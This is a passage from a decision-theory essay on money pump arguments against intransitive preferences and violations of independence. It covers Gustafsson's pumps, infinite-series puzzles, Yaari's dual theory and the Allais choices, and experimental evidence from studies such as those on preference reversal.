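A margin can also be positive at every level and still limit her total loss. Suppose that while her total is below $40, she pays half the remaining amount for each contract, and that she would pay $20 for each contract if her total reached $40. She would pay something at every level, but her total never reaches $40. The condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some further payment is always worth making, is therefore too weak to guarantee a large loss.

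Now suppose her margin after paying c dollars is e^(−c) dollars. Her first payment is $1, her second is about 37 cents, and her third is about 25 cents. This margin is continuous and never zero, so her total has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. Each payment changes e^c to

e^c × e^(e^(−c)),

which is slightly more than e^c + 1. After n payments, e^c is therefore a little more than n + 1, and her total is a little more than the natural logarithm of n + 1.

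| Total paid | Number of payments | Time at one payment a second |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | about 145 | about 2½ minutes |
| $10 | about 22,000 | about 6 hours |
| $20 | about 485 million | about 15 years |

The payments that halve shrink by half at every trade. These shrink according to how much she has already paid, so as they get smaller, they also shrink more slowly. The candidate who values rank half as much for every $500 she pays is an example. If all three of her preferences start with a margin of $100 and fade at that rate, she will lose $5,000 after about 7,400 payments and $10,000 after about 7.6 million.

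The same arithmetic applies to the upfront pump, with offers in place of payments. To take $20 from someone with a margin of e^(−c), the dean would need a list of about 485 million offers, but he would make only the first.

These calculations assume that money comes in arbitrarily small amounts. If all payments are in whole cents, the candidate with a margin of e^(−c) stops at $4.61.

### Any sum, but not an infinite sum

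The dean can take any finite sum by choosing a suitable list of offers, provided that the preferences on the list hold. It doesn't follow that he can take an infinite sum. He begins with his highest price, so if his prices had no upper limit, he would have no first offer to make. The proof also begins with the last offer, which an infinite series may not have.

Infinite series of offers cause a different problem for money pump arguments, since some of them seem to exploit people whose preferences are beyond criticism. Gustafsson describes one that he calls the Infinite Money Pump. With dollar amounts added, it works like this. An exploiter offers someone a dollar, then a second dollar, then a third, and so on without end. She can refuse the next dollar at any time and leave with the money she has. But if she accepts every dollar, she has to give them all back and pay one of her own. (We can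 imagine that he makes the offers faster and faster, so that all of them fit into an hour.)

She prefers more money to less, which is hardly irrational. However many dollars she has, one more seems better, and she can always stop later. But if she reasons this way every time, she pays a dollar she could have kept by refusing the first offer. If being exploitable shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, it seems to show that wanting more money is irrational too.

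Gustafsson replies that foresight protects her. If rationality required her to accept every offer, she would foresee at the first one that accepting would lead her to accept all the rest and lose a dollar, while refusing would cost her nothing. She should therefore refuse, contradicting the supposition. To show that rationality does not even permit her to accept them all, he adds the principle that it is irrational to choose an option that could lead, through choices that are not irrational, to something worse than every result the alternative could lead to in the same way. If she were permitted to accept every offer, accepting the first would be irrational by this principle, because it could lead to a loss and refusing could not.

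This does not tell her when to stop. Always ending such a series at the first chance is not a safe rule either. Suppose the exploiter begins by offering to leave her alone for 50 cents, and starts handing out dollars only if she declines. If she followed that rule, she would pay the 50 cents.

Gustafsson sketches an answer in which the agent acts only on reasons that she would still find compelling later. She has a good reason not to pay 50 cents only to leave with what she came with, since she does not want to pay for something she can keep for free. But she has no good reason to stop at any particular number of dollars. If she plans to stop at a million, she will see nothing special about a million when she gets there, and she will want to go on.

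The advice is hard to accept, because it tells her to leave with nothing when she could have had a million dollars. An arbitrary stopping point seems better if she can stick to it. Gustafsson considers letting chance decide when she stops. If she refuses each offer with a probability of one in a thousand, she is certain to stop eventually, and on average she leaves with $999. He warns that when the time comes to stop, she may be tempted to roll the dice again.

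His defence relies on a single refusal ending the series. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case where it doesn't. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She wants as much apple as she can get, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden of Eden, and God will expel her if she takes infinitely many pieces. One piece never makes the difference between finitely many and infinitely many. For each piece, she is better off taking it whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and God expels her.

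We can turn this into a money pump. An exploiter offers someone gifts of 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which add up to $1. If she takes infinitely many of them, she owes him $2. He offers each gift whether or not she took the earlier ones. Each gift leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, but if she takes them all, she loses a dollar. Gustafsson's proof doesn't help her, because if she expects to take all the later gifts, she will owe the $2 even if she refuses the first, so she is better off taking the 50 cents.

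Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve had to decide about all the pieces at once, rationality would not require her to take each one, even though taking it is better whatever she does with the others. If she decides piece by piece, she can save herself if she can bind herself to a plan, or if refusing one piece would lead her to refuse the rest. If neither condition holds, they accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. In their view, Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, and she has done nothing irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we should not excuse a decision rule on the ground that it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves, since this excuse would have surprising consequences in other debates about decision theory.

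*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* concludes that if no solution to such puzzles works, money pump arguments are invalid. That conclusion is too strong if it covers arguments that use only finite series. The case of someone who takes infinitely many gifts and loses a dollar shows that being exploited through an infinite series is not always a sign of irrationality. In a finite series, a person with transitive preferences over sure amounts can reason back from the last offer, and she never ends up with less than if she had refused every offer. The Ruinous Upfront Money Pump uses only a finite series, however large the sum.

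A series of bets that Vann McGee published in 1999 raises a similar difficulty. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues give, the first bet wins $3 if tails first comes up on toss 1 and loses $1 if it never comes up. The second loses $4 if tails first comes up on toss 1 and wins $9 if it first comes up on toss 2. The third loses $10 on toss 2 and wins $21 on toss 3, and so on, with growing stakes. The first bet has an expected value of $1.50, the second 25 cents, and each later bet half as much as the one before. Every bet is therefore worth taking on its own. But a bettor who takes them all loses a dollar overall, whenever tails comes up. If it first comes up on toss 2, she wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third.

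Any finite number of these bets is a good deal. The first ten have an expected value of just under $2. She will probably lose a dollar, but she has one chance in 1,024 of winning $3,069. When we add the remaining bets, each possible large win comes with a slightly larger loss on the next bet, and her expected gain of nearly $2 becomes a certain loss of $1.

Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, traces the problem to stakes that grow without limit. If the bettor's running total had to stay within fixed limits, the expected value of the first n bets would approach that of the whole series, and bets worth taking individually could not add up to a certain loss. Lopez-Wild agrees with McGee that a certain loss is not a sign of irrationality if even someone with flawless beliefs could not avoid it, but holds that an avoidable one is. By that test, the dean's list counts against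 the candidate, since someone with transitive preferences would never accept the first offer.

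## Building and scaling a pump against violations of independence

The dean's list of offers does not work on someone whose preferences are transitive. But such a person may still violate independence, and Gustafsson has a pump for her too, which he calls the Independence Money Pump. (Peter Hammond published a similar argument in 1988.) Suppose she prefers A to B. But if a coin toss will give her C on tails, she would rather have B than A on heads. As before, XpY is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. Her preferences are

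A ≻ B, and BpC ≻ ApC.

### Paying before the toss

She holds a ticket for BpC, so she will get B if the coin lands heads and C if it lands tails. (If p is not one half, the coin is loaded.) An exploiter tells her in advance what he will do. Before the toss, he will ask for a small payment e to leave her alone. If she refuses and the coin lands heads, he will offer to swap her B for A at no charge. If it lands tails, he will offer nothing.

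| Her choices | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | B − e | C − e |
| She refuses, and keeps B on heads | B | C |
| She refuses, and swaps B for A on heads | A | C |

We start with her last choice, which is between A and B if the coin lands heads. She prefers A, so she knows before the toss that refusing to pay will get her A on heads and C on tails, which is ApC. Paying gets her BpC less e. She prefers BpC to ApC, so if e is small enough, she pays. But she could have refused to pay and then kept B, which would have left her better off by e however the coin landed.

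This pump needs a margin for only one preference, BpC − e ≻ ApC. Like the Upfront Money Pump, it does not need stability. Both end once the agent has paid, so she needs to trust her own rationality only while she has made no mistake.

The exploiter's last offer is free, and the agent could turn it down. She pays to avoid having to choose after she has seen how the coin landed. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of independence leads to aversion to information in some situation.

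Gustafsson also assumes that only the options still open to an agent should guide her choice. Once the coin has landed heads, it should not matter that she might have got C. Most defences of people who violate independence reject this assumption. A resolute person, for example, would refuse to pay and then turn down A on heads because that was her plan. Gustafsson objects that she would then be choosing against her own preference at the moment of choice, when that preference already reflects everything she cares about. Resoluteness seems more attractive here than it does for cyclic preferences, since she at least has a plan that she prefers to all the others. But if she still prefers A after the coin lands, it is hard to see why having made the plan gives her any reason to follow it.

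The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* defends resolute choice and also argues that people can avoid money pumps by predicting their later choices. Prediction does protect against the pump the post describes, in which the exploiter charges once before the toss and again after it, but not against the Independence Money Pump, where the agent pays because she predicts that she will swap. The post concedes that someone who predicts her choices may settle for a plan that looks dominated at the outset, and paying e for a ticket she already has is such a plan.

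### Stronger forms of independence

The pump supports only a weak form of independence, which forbids someone who prefers A to B from preferring BpC to ApC but allows her to be indifferent between them. Expected utility theory requires the stronger axiom that she prefer ApC. Gustafsson notes that the weak form cannot replace this axiom, even if we keep the other three axioms.

Suppose, then, that A ≻ B and ApC ∼ BpC. Gustafsson makes A slightly worse.

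1. Her preference for A has a margin, so A − e ≻ B for some small e.
2. A chance of A is better than the same chance of A − e, so ApC ≻ (A − e)pC.
3. She is indifferent between ApC and BpC, so by transitivity BpC ≻ (A − e)pC.
4. She now prefers A − e to B, but prefers BpC to (A − e)pC. The exploiter can use the original pump with A − e in place of A.

Step 3 requires transitivity, and the argument also requires completeness to rule out that she cannot compare the lotteries at all. Step 2 relies on a dominance principle, which is the strong form of independence limited to options that differ only by a souring. Gustafsson points out that Lara Buchak, a prominent defender of people who violate independence, accepts an even stronger dominance principle. But by assuming dominance, the argument excludes someone who ignores every chance below one in a thousand. She would be indifferent between a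 one-in-10,000 chance of $100 and the same chance of $99, so she would reject step 2.

An even stronger form of independence also rules out being indifferent between A and B while preferring ApC to BpC. Gustafsson defends it by making both A and C slightly worse, which requires the further premise that the soured version of an option is always worse than the original.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. It involves four lotteries.

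| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| L₄ | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂ because L₁ makes them rich for certain. They also prefer L₄ to L₃, because they will probably get nothing either way and L₄ has the larger prize. But the two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries give $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Changing this shared result reverses the preference.

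The Independence Money Pump does not apply directly to the Allais choices, because it requires a preference between a sure $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million, which those choices do not reveal. Gustafsson therefore uses another pump. With dollar amounts added, it works like this.

The victim prefers L₄ to L₃ and L₁ to L₂, but she holds a ticket that will give her L₃ if a fair coin lands heads and L₂ if it lands tails. Before the toss, the exploiter asks for $1,000 to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will wait for the toss and then offer, for $2,000, to replace L₃ with L₄ after heads or L₂ with L₁ after tails. Suppose both preferences are strong enough that she would accept either offer.

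If she refuses to pay at the start, then, she will pay $2,000 and get either L₄ or L₁. An even chance of L₄ or L₁ gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, the same as the ticket she already holds. Refusing would therefore cost her $2,000 without changing her chances, so she pays the $1,000.

*On The Independence Axiom* defends the Allais choices on the ground that a sure million provides a floor, which changes how much risk it makes sense to take. This may well explain why someone would choose L₁ over L₂. It does not help her with the ticket, because before the toss she has no floor to protect. (Gustafsson uses the same pump against the Ellsberg choices, in which people prefer known chances to unknown ones.)

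### A ticket holder with stable preferences

Gustafsson extends his money pump against cyclic preferences until it extracts a million dollars, but his Independence Money Pump extracts only a single payment. To see whether stability would let an exploiter repeat it, we need someone who violates independence but whose preferences stay the same under every uniform improvement and charge.

We can find one in Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*. Yaari replaced independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. In the resulting theory, a person treats every dollar alike but gives unequal weight to equal changes in probability. The value of a gamble X that never loses money is

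V(X) = ∫ f(P(X > t)) dt,

where t runs over all amounts from zero up and P(X > t) is the chance of getting more than t. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) gives essentially this formula, with a continuous function f that never decreases. The theory is one of the rank-dependent theories, in which the weight of a prize depends on how it ranks among the other possible prizes.

Suppose f squares the probability, so an even chance of doing better has a weight of one quarter. To value a gamble, we start with its smallest prize and add each increase to the next larger prize, multiplied by the square of the probability of winning at least that larger prize. Let A be $100 for certain, B an even chance of $250 or nothing, C $250 for certain, and p one half.

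| Prospect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $100 |
| B | 250 × (½)² | $62.50 |
| ApC | 100 + 150 × (½)² | $137.50 |
| BpC | 250 × (¾)² | $140.625 |

She prefers A to B by $37.50, but she prefers BpC to ApC by $3.125. Replacing A with B in the lottery takes away $43.75 of its value to her, because she is no longer sure of at least $100. But it also raises her chance of the full $250 from a half to three quarters, which adds $46.875. If she holds a ticket for BpC, an exploiter can therefore charge her up to $3.12 to leave her alone.

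Adding $1,000 to every prize adds $1,000 to every value, so adding a sure sum doesn't change her preferences. In this respect she resembles someone with constant absolute risk aversion. Each of her preferences also has a fixed margin. If repeating the pump required only that her preferences be stable, the exploiter could collect $3.12 as often as he liked.

### Repeating the pump

Suppose she has many tickets for BpC, and the exploiter announces one round for each. In every round he tosses fresh coins, makes the same offers as before and pays out her prize before he starts the next round. If she considers each round on its own, she pays $3.12 every time, and 1,000 rounds cost her $3,120.

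If she looks ahead, her choices also depend on the tickets she has not yet used, whose outcomes are still uncertain. Whatever she has already won or paid is a sure sum and does not affect her choices.

She weights a gamble's chance of paying more than any amount t by squaring it, which gives the chance that two independent plays both pay more than t. She therefore values the gamble at the average prize from the worse of two plays, which equals the gamble's average prize minus half the average gap between the two plays. B pays $0 or $250 with equal chance, so its average prize is $125. Two plays of B differ by $250 half the time, so the average gap is $125 and B is worth $62.50 to her.

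Now suppose she has B and some later tickets, and imagine playing all of them out twice. If the later tickets give the same total both times, B adds to the gap just as it would on its own. If the totals differ, they differ by at least $250, since every prize is $250 or nothing. B is then as likely to narrow the gap by $250 as to widen it, and on average it makes no difference. The risk in B therefore costs her $62.50 multiplied by the chance of a tie, so B is worth

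$125 − $62.50 × (chance of a tie).

She will swap B for $100 only if the chance of a tie is above 40%.

| Later tickets | Chance of a tie | What B is worth to her | Her choice on heads | Most she would pay before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $62.50 | Takes A, by $37.50 | about $3.12 |
| 1 | 62.5% | $85.94 | Takes A, by $14.06 | about $6.64 |
| 2 | 46.1% | $96.19 | Takes A, by $3.81 | about $8.18 |
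| 3 | 37.6% | $101.50 | Keeps B, by $1.50 | nothing |
| 10 | 20.5% | $112.17 | Keeps B, by $12.17 | nothing |
| 100 | 6.5% | $120.93 | Keeps B, by $20.93 | nothing |

With three tickets still to come, she would keep B, so she expects to lose nothing by refusing to pay, and she refuses. The same is true with any larger number of tickets, because each additional ticket breaks more ties than it creates. If the exploiter announces 100 rounds, she pays nothing in the first 97, then about $8.18, $6.64 and $3.12 in the last three. He gets less than $18 in total, even if he announces a million rounds.

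As the number of tickets to come increases, the amount she would pay rises and then drops to zero. It rises at first because the risk in a single ticket matters less to her and its average prize matters more. Since the swap would lower her ticket's average prize by $12.50, she becomes more willing to pay to prevent it. With three tickets to come, she can rely on herself to refuse the swap, so she no longer needs to pay.

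The exploiter can collect more by changing A from round to round. With three later tickets, offering her $102 instead of $100 is enough to make her swap, and she would pay $7.78 to avoid the offer. If he always sets A just above what B is worth to her, he can collect up to about $97 over ten rounds, $250 over 100 rounds and $2,100 over 10,000. The total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, without limit if money comes in arbitrarily small amounts. But he has to know how she weights probabilities and work out a new offer for each round, whereas the dean could use the same three contracts all the way down his list.

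Stability under sure sums is therefore not enough to make the same pump work repeatedly. In the pump for cycles, only the candidate's earlier payments, which were sure sums, changed from one comparison to the next, but here the unresolved tickets change too.

### Risk from other sources

The exploiter may fail even in a single round, because most people already have uncertain wealth. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion (2020)* models someone with uncertain wealth who must accept or reject a gamble. Suppose our ticket holder's other wealth follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $200. B is then worth about $104 to her, so she would keep it and has no reason to pay the first $3.12.

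Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if gamble X has a higher average than gamble Y, then X + Z dominates Y + Z for some independent background risk Z. That is, X + Z gives at least as good a chance as Y + Z of getting more than any given amount of money. Anyone who faces Z and respects dominance will therefore prefer X to Y, whether or not she satisfies independence. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make accepting dominate declining.

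This result helps explain why the ticket holder comes to prefer B, which averages $125, to a sure $100, but it does not guarantee that everyone would. The background risk must have thick tails, meaning very large gains and losses are more likely than in a normal distribution. A stack of tickets with limited prizes never makes B dominant, because she could lose every toss and end up with nothing, whereas A would have guaranteed her $100.

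### Who would pay in every round

Someone who cared enough about that worst case would keep swapping. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) distinguish two conditions that help identify such people. Preferences are wealth invariant if they don't change when the same sure sum is added to both options, and risk invariant if they don't change when the same independent gamble with an average of zero is added to both. The two conditions are equivalent for people who obey expected utility theory, but in general neither implies the other. Our ticket holder's preferences satisfy wealth invariance but not risk invariance.

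Mu and colleagues show that if a person has both properties, respects dominance and satisfies a continuity condition, they value a gamble with bounded prizes at a weighted average of the values that people with different levels of constant absolute risk aversion would give it. The values being averaged can include the gamble's average, worst and best prizes, which are limiting cases. Unless all the weight falls on one value, the person violates expected utility theory.

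For example, suppose someone values a gamble at half its average prize plus half its worst prize. Keep A and B as they are, but let C be nothing.

| Prospect | Average prize | Worst prize | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| B | $125 | $0 | $62.50 |
| ApC | $50 | $0 | $25 |
| BpC | $62.50 | $0 | $31.25 |

She prefers A to B, and BpC to ApC, so the pump works on her at any price below $6.25. When she holds several independent tickets, their average prizes add up and so do their worst prizes, so the later tickets never affect her choice between A and B. At $6 a round, she loses just over $1 million in 166,667 rounds, even though she foresees all of them.

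This depends on prizes having limits. Pomatto and colleagues show that if we allow gambles with unlimited prizes whose moments (the averages of the prize's powers) are all finite, then the only way to respect dominance and have values that add up across independent gambles is to value each gamble by its average prize alone. Someone who does that satisfies independence, so this pump does not work against her.

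Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, drops dominance and instead assumes that people never prefer a more spread-out gamble with the same average. If every gamble under consideration has finite variance, a gamble's value must then be its average minus a fixed multiple (possibly zero) of its variance. If some have infinite variance, a gamble's value must be its average.

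A person who subtracts 0.0018 times the variance from a gamble's expected value would pay up to $1.53 in every round for the original tickets, however many rounds remained. But she would also pay up to $7.82 to get rid of a free one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $1,000, so her preferences are clearly faulty even without a pump.

Mu and colleagues also show that people whose values are additive can make independent decisions separately without ever ending up with a dominated combination, and that under mild conditions only such people can. Our ticket holder's values are not additive, so if she judged every decision separately, she would choose a dominated combination in some pair of decisions, even though no sure sum ever changes her mind.

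### Raising the stakes

An exploiter who wants a large sum from her can scale up the prizes instead of repeating the pump. In the dual theory, multiplying every prize by the same number also multiplies the value of every gamble, and therefore the amount she would pay, by that number.

| Prizes multiplied by | A | C, and the prize in B | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $250 | about $3.12 |
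| 1,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | about $3,125 |
| 320,000 | $32 million | $80 million | about $1 million |

She makes this payment once, for one ticket, so no later rounds can affect it. Large stakes also reduce the effect of her other risks. If the prizes are 1,000 times larger, a standard deviation of $200 in her other wealth matters no more than one of 20 cents did with the original prizes.

The exploiter now relies on the ticket holder's preferences being stable under proportional changes, as he did with the Rule 2 candidate. Her preferences are also stable under uniform changes, and she still dislikes risk. No expected-utility agent can have all three of these properties.

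The value of the ticket she already owns limits how much she can lose in practice. The exploiter takes about 2% of that value at any stakes, so for her to lose $1 million, the ticket must be worth $45 million to her. He can raise this share by choosing A more carefully. In the original example, if A pays just over $62.50 instead of $100, she still prefers it to B and would pay almost $31.25, about 22% of what the ticket is worth to her.

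Multiplying the prizes by 1,000 is like giving her 1,000 tickets that all depend on the same tosses. The tickets win and lose together, so one ticket's win can't make up for another's loss. If each ticket had its own tosses, some would win while others lost, and she would mind the risk in each one less. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) think this distinction matters for rationality. In their view, a person with rank-dependent preferences may reasonably accept several bets that together guarantee a loss if the bets can offset one another. They rule out such combinations only when all the bets rise and fall together.

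Published results on large losses mostly concern prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and usually give too much weight to small chances. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) show in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* that, under nearly all versions of the theory in use, a firm can design gambles that bring it arbitrarily high expected profits. Liu, Miller and Psomas find in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer* that a seller can get arbitrarily high revenue by offering extreme lotteries to a mildly optimistic buyer. In both cases the buyer loses on average, but a lucky buyer may gain. The Independence Money Pump causes a smaller loss relative to the stakes, but the loss occurs whichever way the coin lands.

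Repeated gambling can also ruin someone who does not foresee that she will change her plans. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack consider such a gambler with prospect theory preferences. She plans to stop if she loses a little and to continue if she wins. After a small loss, however, a new plan of the same kind looks attractive, so she keeps gambling. In a casino where she loses money on average, she almost surely goes bankrupt. In *Never, Ever Getting Started*, Strack and Ebert consider a gambler who knows that her plans will change but cannot commit to one. Under most versions of prospect theory, she never gambles, so she avoids ruin but also turns down bets with arbitrarily high expected gains.

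## Testing whether real choices survive a uniform change

So far, we have chosen the preferences of the candidate and the ticket holder to suit the argument. Psychologists and economists have made uniform changes to the options facing real people, who often chose differently afterward. Most of these researchers were not testing the money pump argument, so we have to work out what their results mean for it.

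### A small sum added to both options

Urminsky and Kivetz, in *Scope Insensitivity and the "Mere Token" Effect*, asked 311 adults in an internet survey to choose between two delayed payments. Half were offered $900 in a year or $300 in a week, and 38% chose the $900. The other half had the same choice with $50 in three days added to both options, and 52% chose the option with the $900.

The effect also appeared in risky choices. In another survey, 773 people chose between a 30% chance of $1,000 and a 50% chance of $300. When both lottery tickets came with a sure $100, which is a uniform improvement, the share who chose the riskier ticket rose from 30% to 45%.

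Each person saw only one version of the question, so we can't tell whose preferences were unstable. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, so if everyone's preferences were stable, the two groups would have differed only by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 percentage points. This suggests that the $100 would change the preferences of about 15% of people, or more if it would move some people in the opposite direction.

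The size of the added sum made no detectable difference. Among 1,459 people choosing between the $900 and the $300, an extra $10 the next day had about the same effect as an extra $200. Guaranteed sums of $25 to $200 also had similar effects on choices between lottery tickets.

Urminsky and Kivetz think that people in these experiments are torn between two goals, such as getting money soon and getting a lot of it. A small immediate payment partly satisfies the first goal, which makes it easier to choose according to the second. On this account, the size of the payment doesn't matter. The effect should also be weaker when people feel less torn, and there is some evidence for this. A sure $100 raised the share of people who chose the riskier lottery ticket by 15 percentage points when the lotteries would pay out immediately, but by only 5 points when everything was delayed by a year. The difference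 between these two effects could easily be due to chance.

The simpler explanation that people take more risks as they get richer, like the person with logarithmic utility, fits the results poorly. She would switch from the safer ticket to the riskier one at a total wealth of about $79, so the sure $100 could change her choice only if she had less than that. Few people answering an internet survey are so poor, and the effect did not vary with income. People may have ignored their other wealth and considered only the money in the question, but then we would expect $200 to change more choices than $25.

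Urminsky and Kivetz also tested this explanation. They offered people a choice between a 50% chance of $1,000 and a 90% chance of a smaller prize, and added a sure $50 to both. If extra dollars are worth less to people the more they have, the $50 should shift more people towards the riskier ticket when the smaller prize is larger. Instead, it raised the share who chose the riskier ticket by 20 percentage points when the smaller prize was $100 and by 2 points when it was $300, and lowered it by 5 points when it was $600. This counts against the simpler explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the number of people who switch also depends on how many were close to indifferent before the $50 was added.

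These experiments show that adding as little as $10 to every option can change people's preferences. But a pump that charges repeatedly works only if preferences survive each further charge, and here nearly all the change came with the first few dollars. If charges had the same effect, the dean might lose some candidates at the first payment and keep charging the rest. We can't be sure of this, because the added sums were gifts and because switches in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

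The dean could also look for people with stronger preferences. In one experiment, 52 students marked on a 110-millimetre line how strongly they preferred one option to the other. Adding $50 to both delayed payments moved the average mark from 63 to 74 millimetres, towards waiting. Both averages are above the midpoint of 55 millimetres, so the average preference became stronger but did not reverse.

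In one experiment by Urminsky and Kivetz, 580 people imagined owing $600 on a credit card. Among those who had seen only neutral material beforehand, 11% chose to pay nothing yet and be charged $10 in interest rather than pay in full. When the card required a minimum payment of $20, 27% chose to pay only the minimum. The requirement raised the smaller payment due now from $0 to $20, but paying in full still cost $600, including the $20. Because the gap between the two payments fell from $600 to $580, the change was not uniform, and the result is little evidence about stability.

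### Raising every salary by the same amount

Duffy and Smith (2013) made much larger changes in *Preference for increasing wages*. They asked students to choose among six pay schedules for an imaginary six-year job. All six paid the same total. The first paid the same salary every year, while the others started lower and ended higher, with the sixth rising the most. Under standard theory, the first schedule is best because money is usually worth more the sooner it arrives, but many people prefer a rising salary.

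In three of their four studies, Duffy and Smith made the raises proportional to the salary, so the changes were not uniform. In the fourth, 93 students saw schedules with the same dollar raises at every salary level.

| Constant salary in schedule 1 | First year in schedule 6 | Last year in schedule 6 |
|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | $8,317 | $23,513 |
| $57,000 | $48,317 | $63,513 |
| $97,000 | $88,317 | $103,513 |

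Each student chose a schedule at five salary levels, including these three. If their preferences were stable, they would have chosen the same schedule every time, but they chose steeper schedules at higher salaries. From the lowest salary level to the highest, the average choice rose by about 0.93 steps on the six-step scale.

Duffy and Smith considered whether this happens because extra dollars matter less to people with higher salaries. They measured the risk attitudes of 230 law students by asking each student to choose among six bonus schemes. More risk-averse students did not show a significantly larger change as salaries rose, so Duffy and Smith do not favour this explanation, but they admit that their measure may be unreliable for such large amounts. The choices were also hypothetical.

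Low first-year pay may be a related explanation. The steepest schedule cuts that pay by only 9% at the highest salary, but by about half at the lowest, to $8,317, which is hard to live on without savings. A student may like a rising salary at both levels but feel able to afford it only at the higher one. Her preferences would then be unstable, but no more irrational than those of the candidate who cares less about rank as she runs out of money.

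The students' preferences were clearly unstable, but only over a very large range of salaries. The highest salary is $80,000 a year above the lowest, or 4,000 steps of $20. If the average is a good guide to individuals, a student would move up by about one schedule over all those steps, and almost any single step would leave her choice unchanged. An exploiter who wants $60 can therefore be fairly confident that her preferences will stay the same, but one who wants a large part of her salary can't assume this.

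### Attempts to run the pump

A few researchers have tried to take money from people whose choices are inconsistent. They used a pattern called preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic, the psychologists who discovered it, give a transcript of an interview with a student who did this.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Student's price |
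|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 for 1,600 points | 25/36 for 150 points | 550 points |
| Bet B | 35/36 for 400 points | 1/36 for 100 points | 400 points |

The bets have almost the same average payoff, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student chose B every time because he was almost sure to win.

Lichtenstein then took him through an imaginary money pump. She sold him A for 550 points, swapped it for B, and bought B back for 401. This left him with no bet and 149 fewer points than he started with. He noticed immediately, and asked how many times they were going to do this. He admitted that his answers were inconsistent but was reluctant to change them. He didn't think A was worth less than 400 points, and he was sure he would be happier playing B.

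This student's behavior is common. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the main experiments. In one of the first with real payoffs, people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one in 32% of cases, and made the opposite reversal in 5%. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the finding as it applied to economics, but found the same pattern.

Braga notes that people's preferences may depend on whether we ask them to choose or to name a price. If so, the reversal may not come from a cycle of preferences, and an exploiter has to keep switching between the two kinds of question, as Lichtenstein did. The Upfront Money Pump might not work on the same person, since it involves only choices.

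Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, made an early connection between these reversals and trading for a sure profit. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people who gave inconsistent answers through cycles of trades that lost them money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that these people quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they applied what they had learned to new pairs of bets. Because Chu and Chu did not let them refuse the trades, the experiment measured how readily people correct their answers, rather than how long they would willingly keep paying.

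Later experiments suggest that people can learn this without losing money. Loomes and colleagues describe one in which Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren reduced reversals just by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples. In an earlier experiment, people also applied the lesson to imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly corrected themselves by lowering the price they put on the riskier bet.

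People seem to learn much less when nobody exploits them. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without a money pump. The gap between people's buying and selling prices narrowed with experience, but preference reversals did not decline. Reversals may cost very little in such settings. Braga reports Glenn Harrison's estimate that inconsistent answers in one well-known experiment cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision. Braga thinks the true cost could be much higher, since Harrison had to assume that people's choices and their prices for the safer bet were correct.

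We can learn little from these experiments about stability under uniform charges. People changed their answers because they saw what was happening to them, and a few small losses probably did not change what the bets were worth to them. Their preferences were unstable in the other sense we distinguished at the beginning, because they changed their minds during the trades. An exploiter who hopes to take a large sum in small payments also has to worry about such changes of mind, which may stop him much sooner than his victim's falling wealth would.

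### Judging each gamble separately

People can also lose money without any cycle or reversal if they make each decision without considering the others. Economists call this narrow bracketing. Rabin and Weizsäcker study it in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* with a pair of decisions that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. The first is between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10. The second is between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Someone who dislikes risking a gain but will take risks to avoid a loss chooses the sure gain and the risky loss.

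| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Gains £2.40 | Loses £7.60 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Gains £2.50 | Loses £7.50 |

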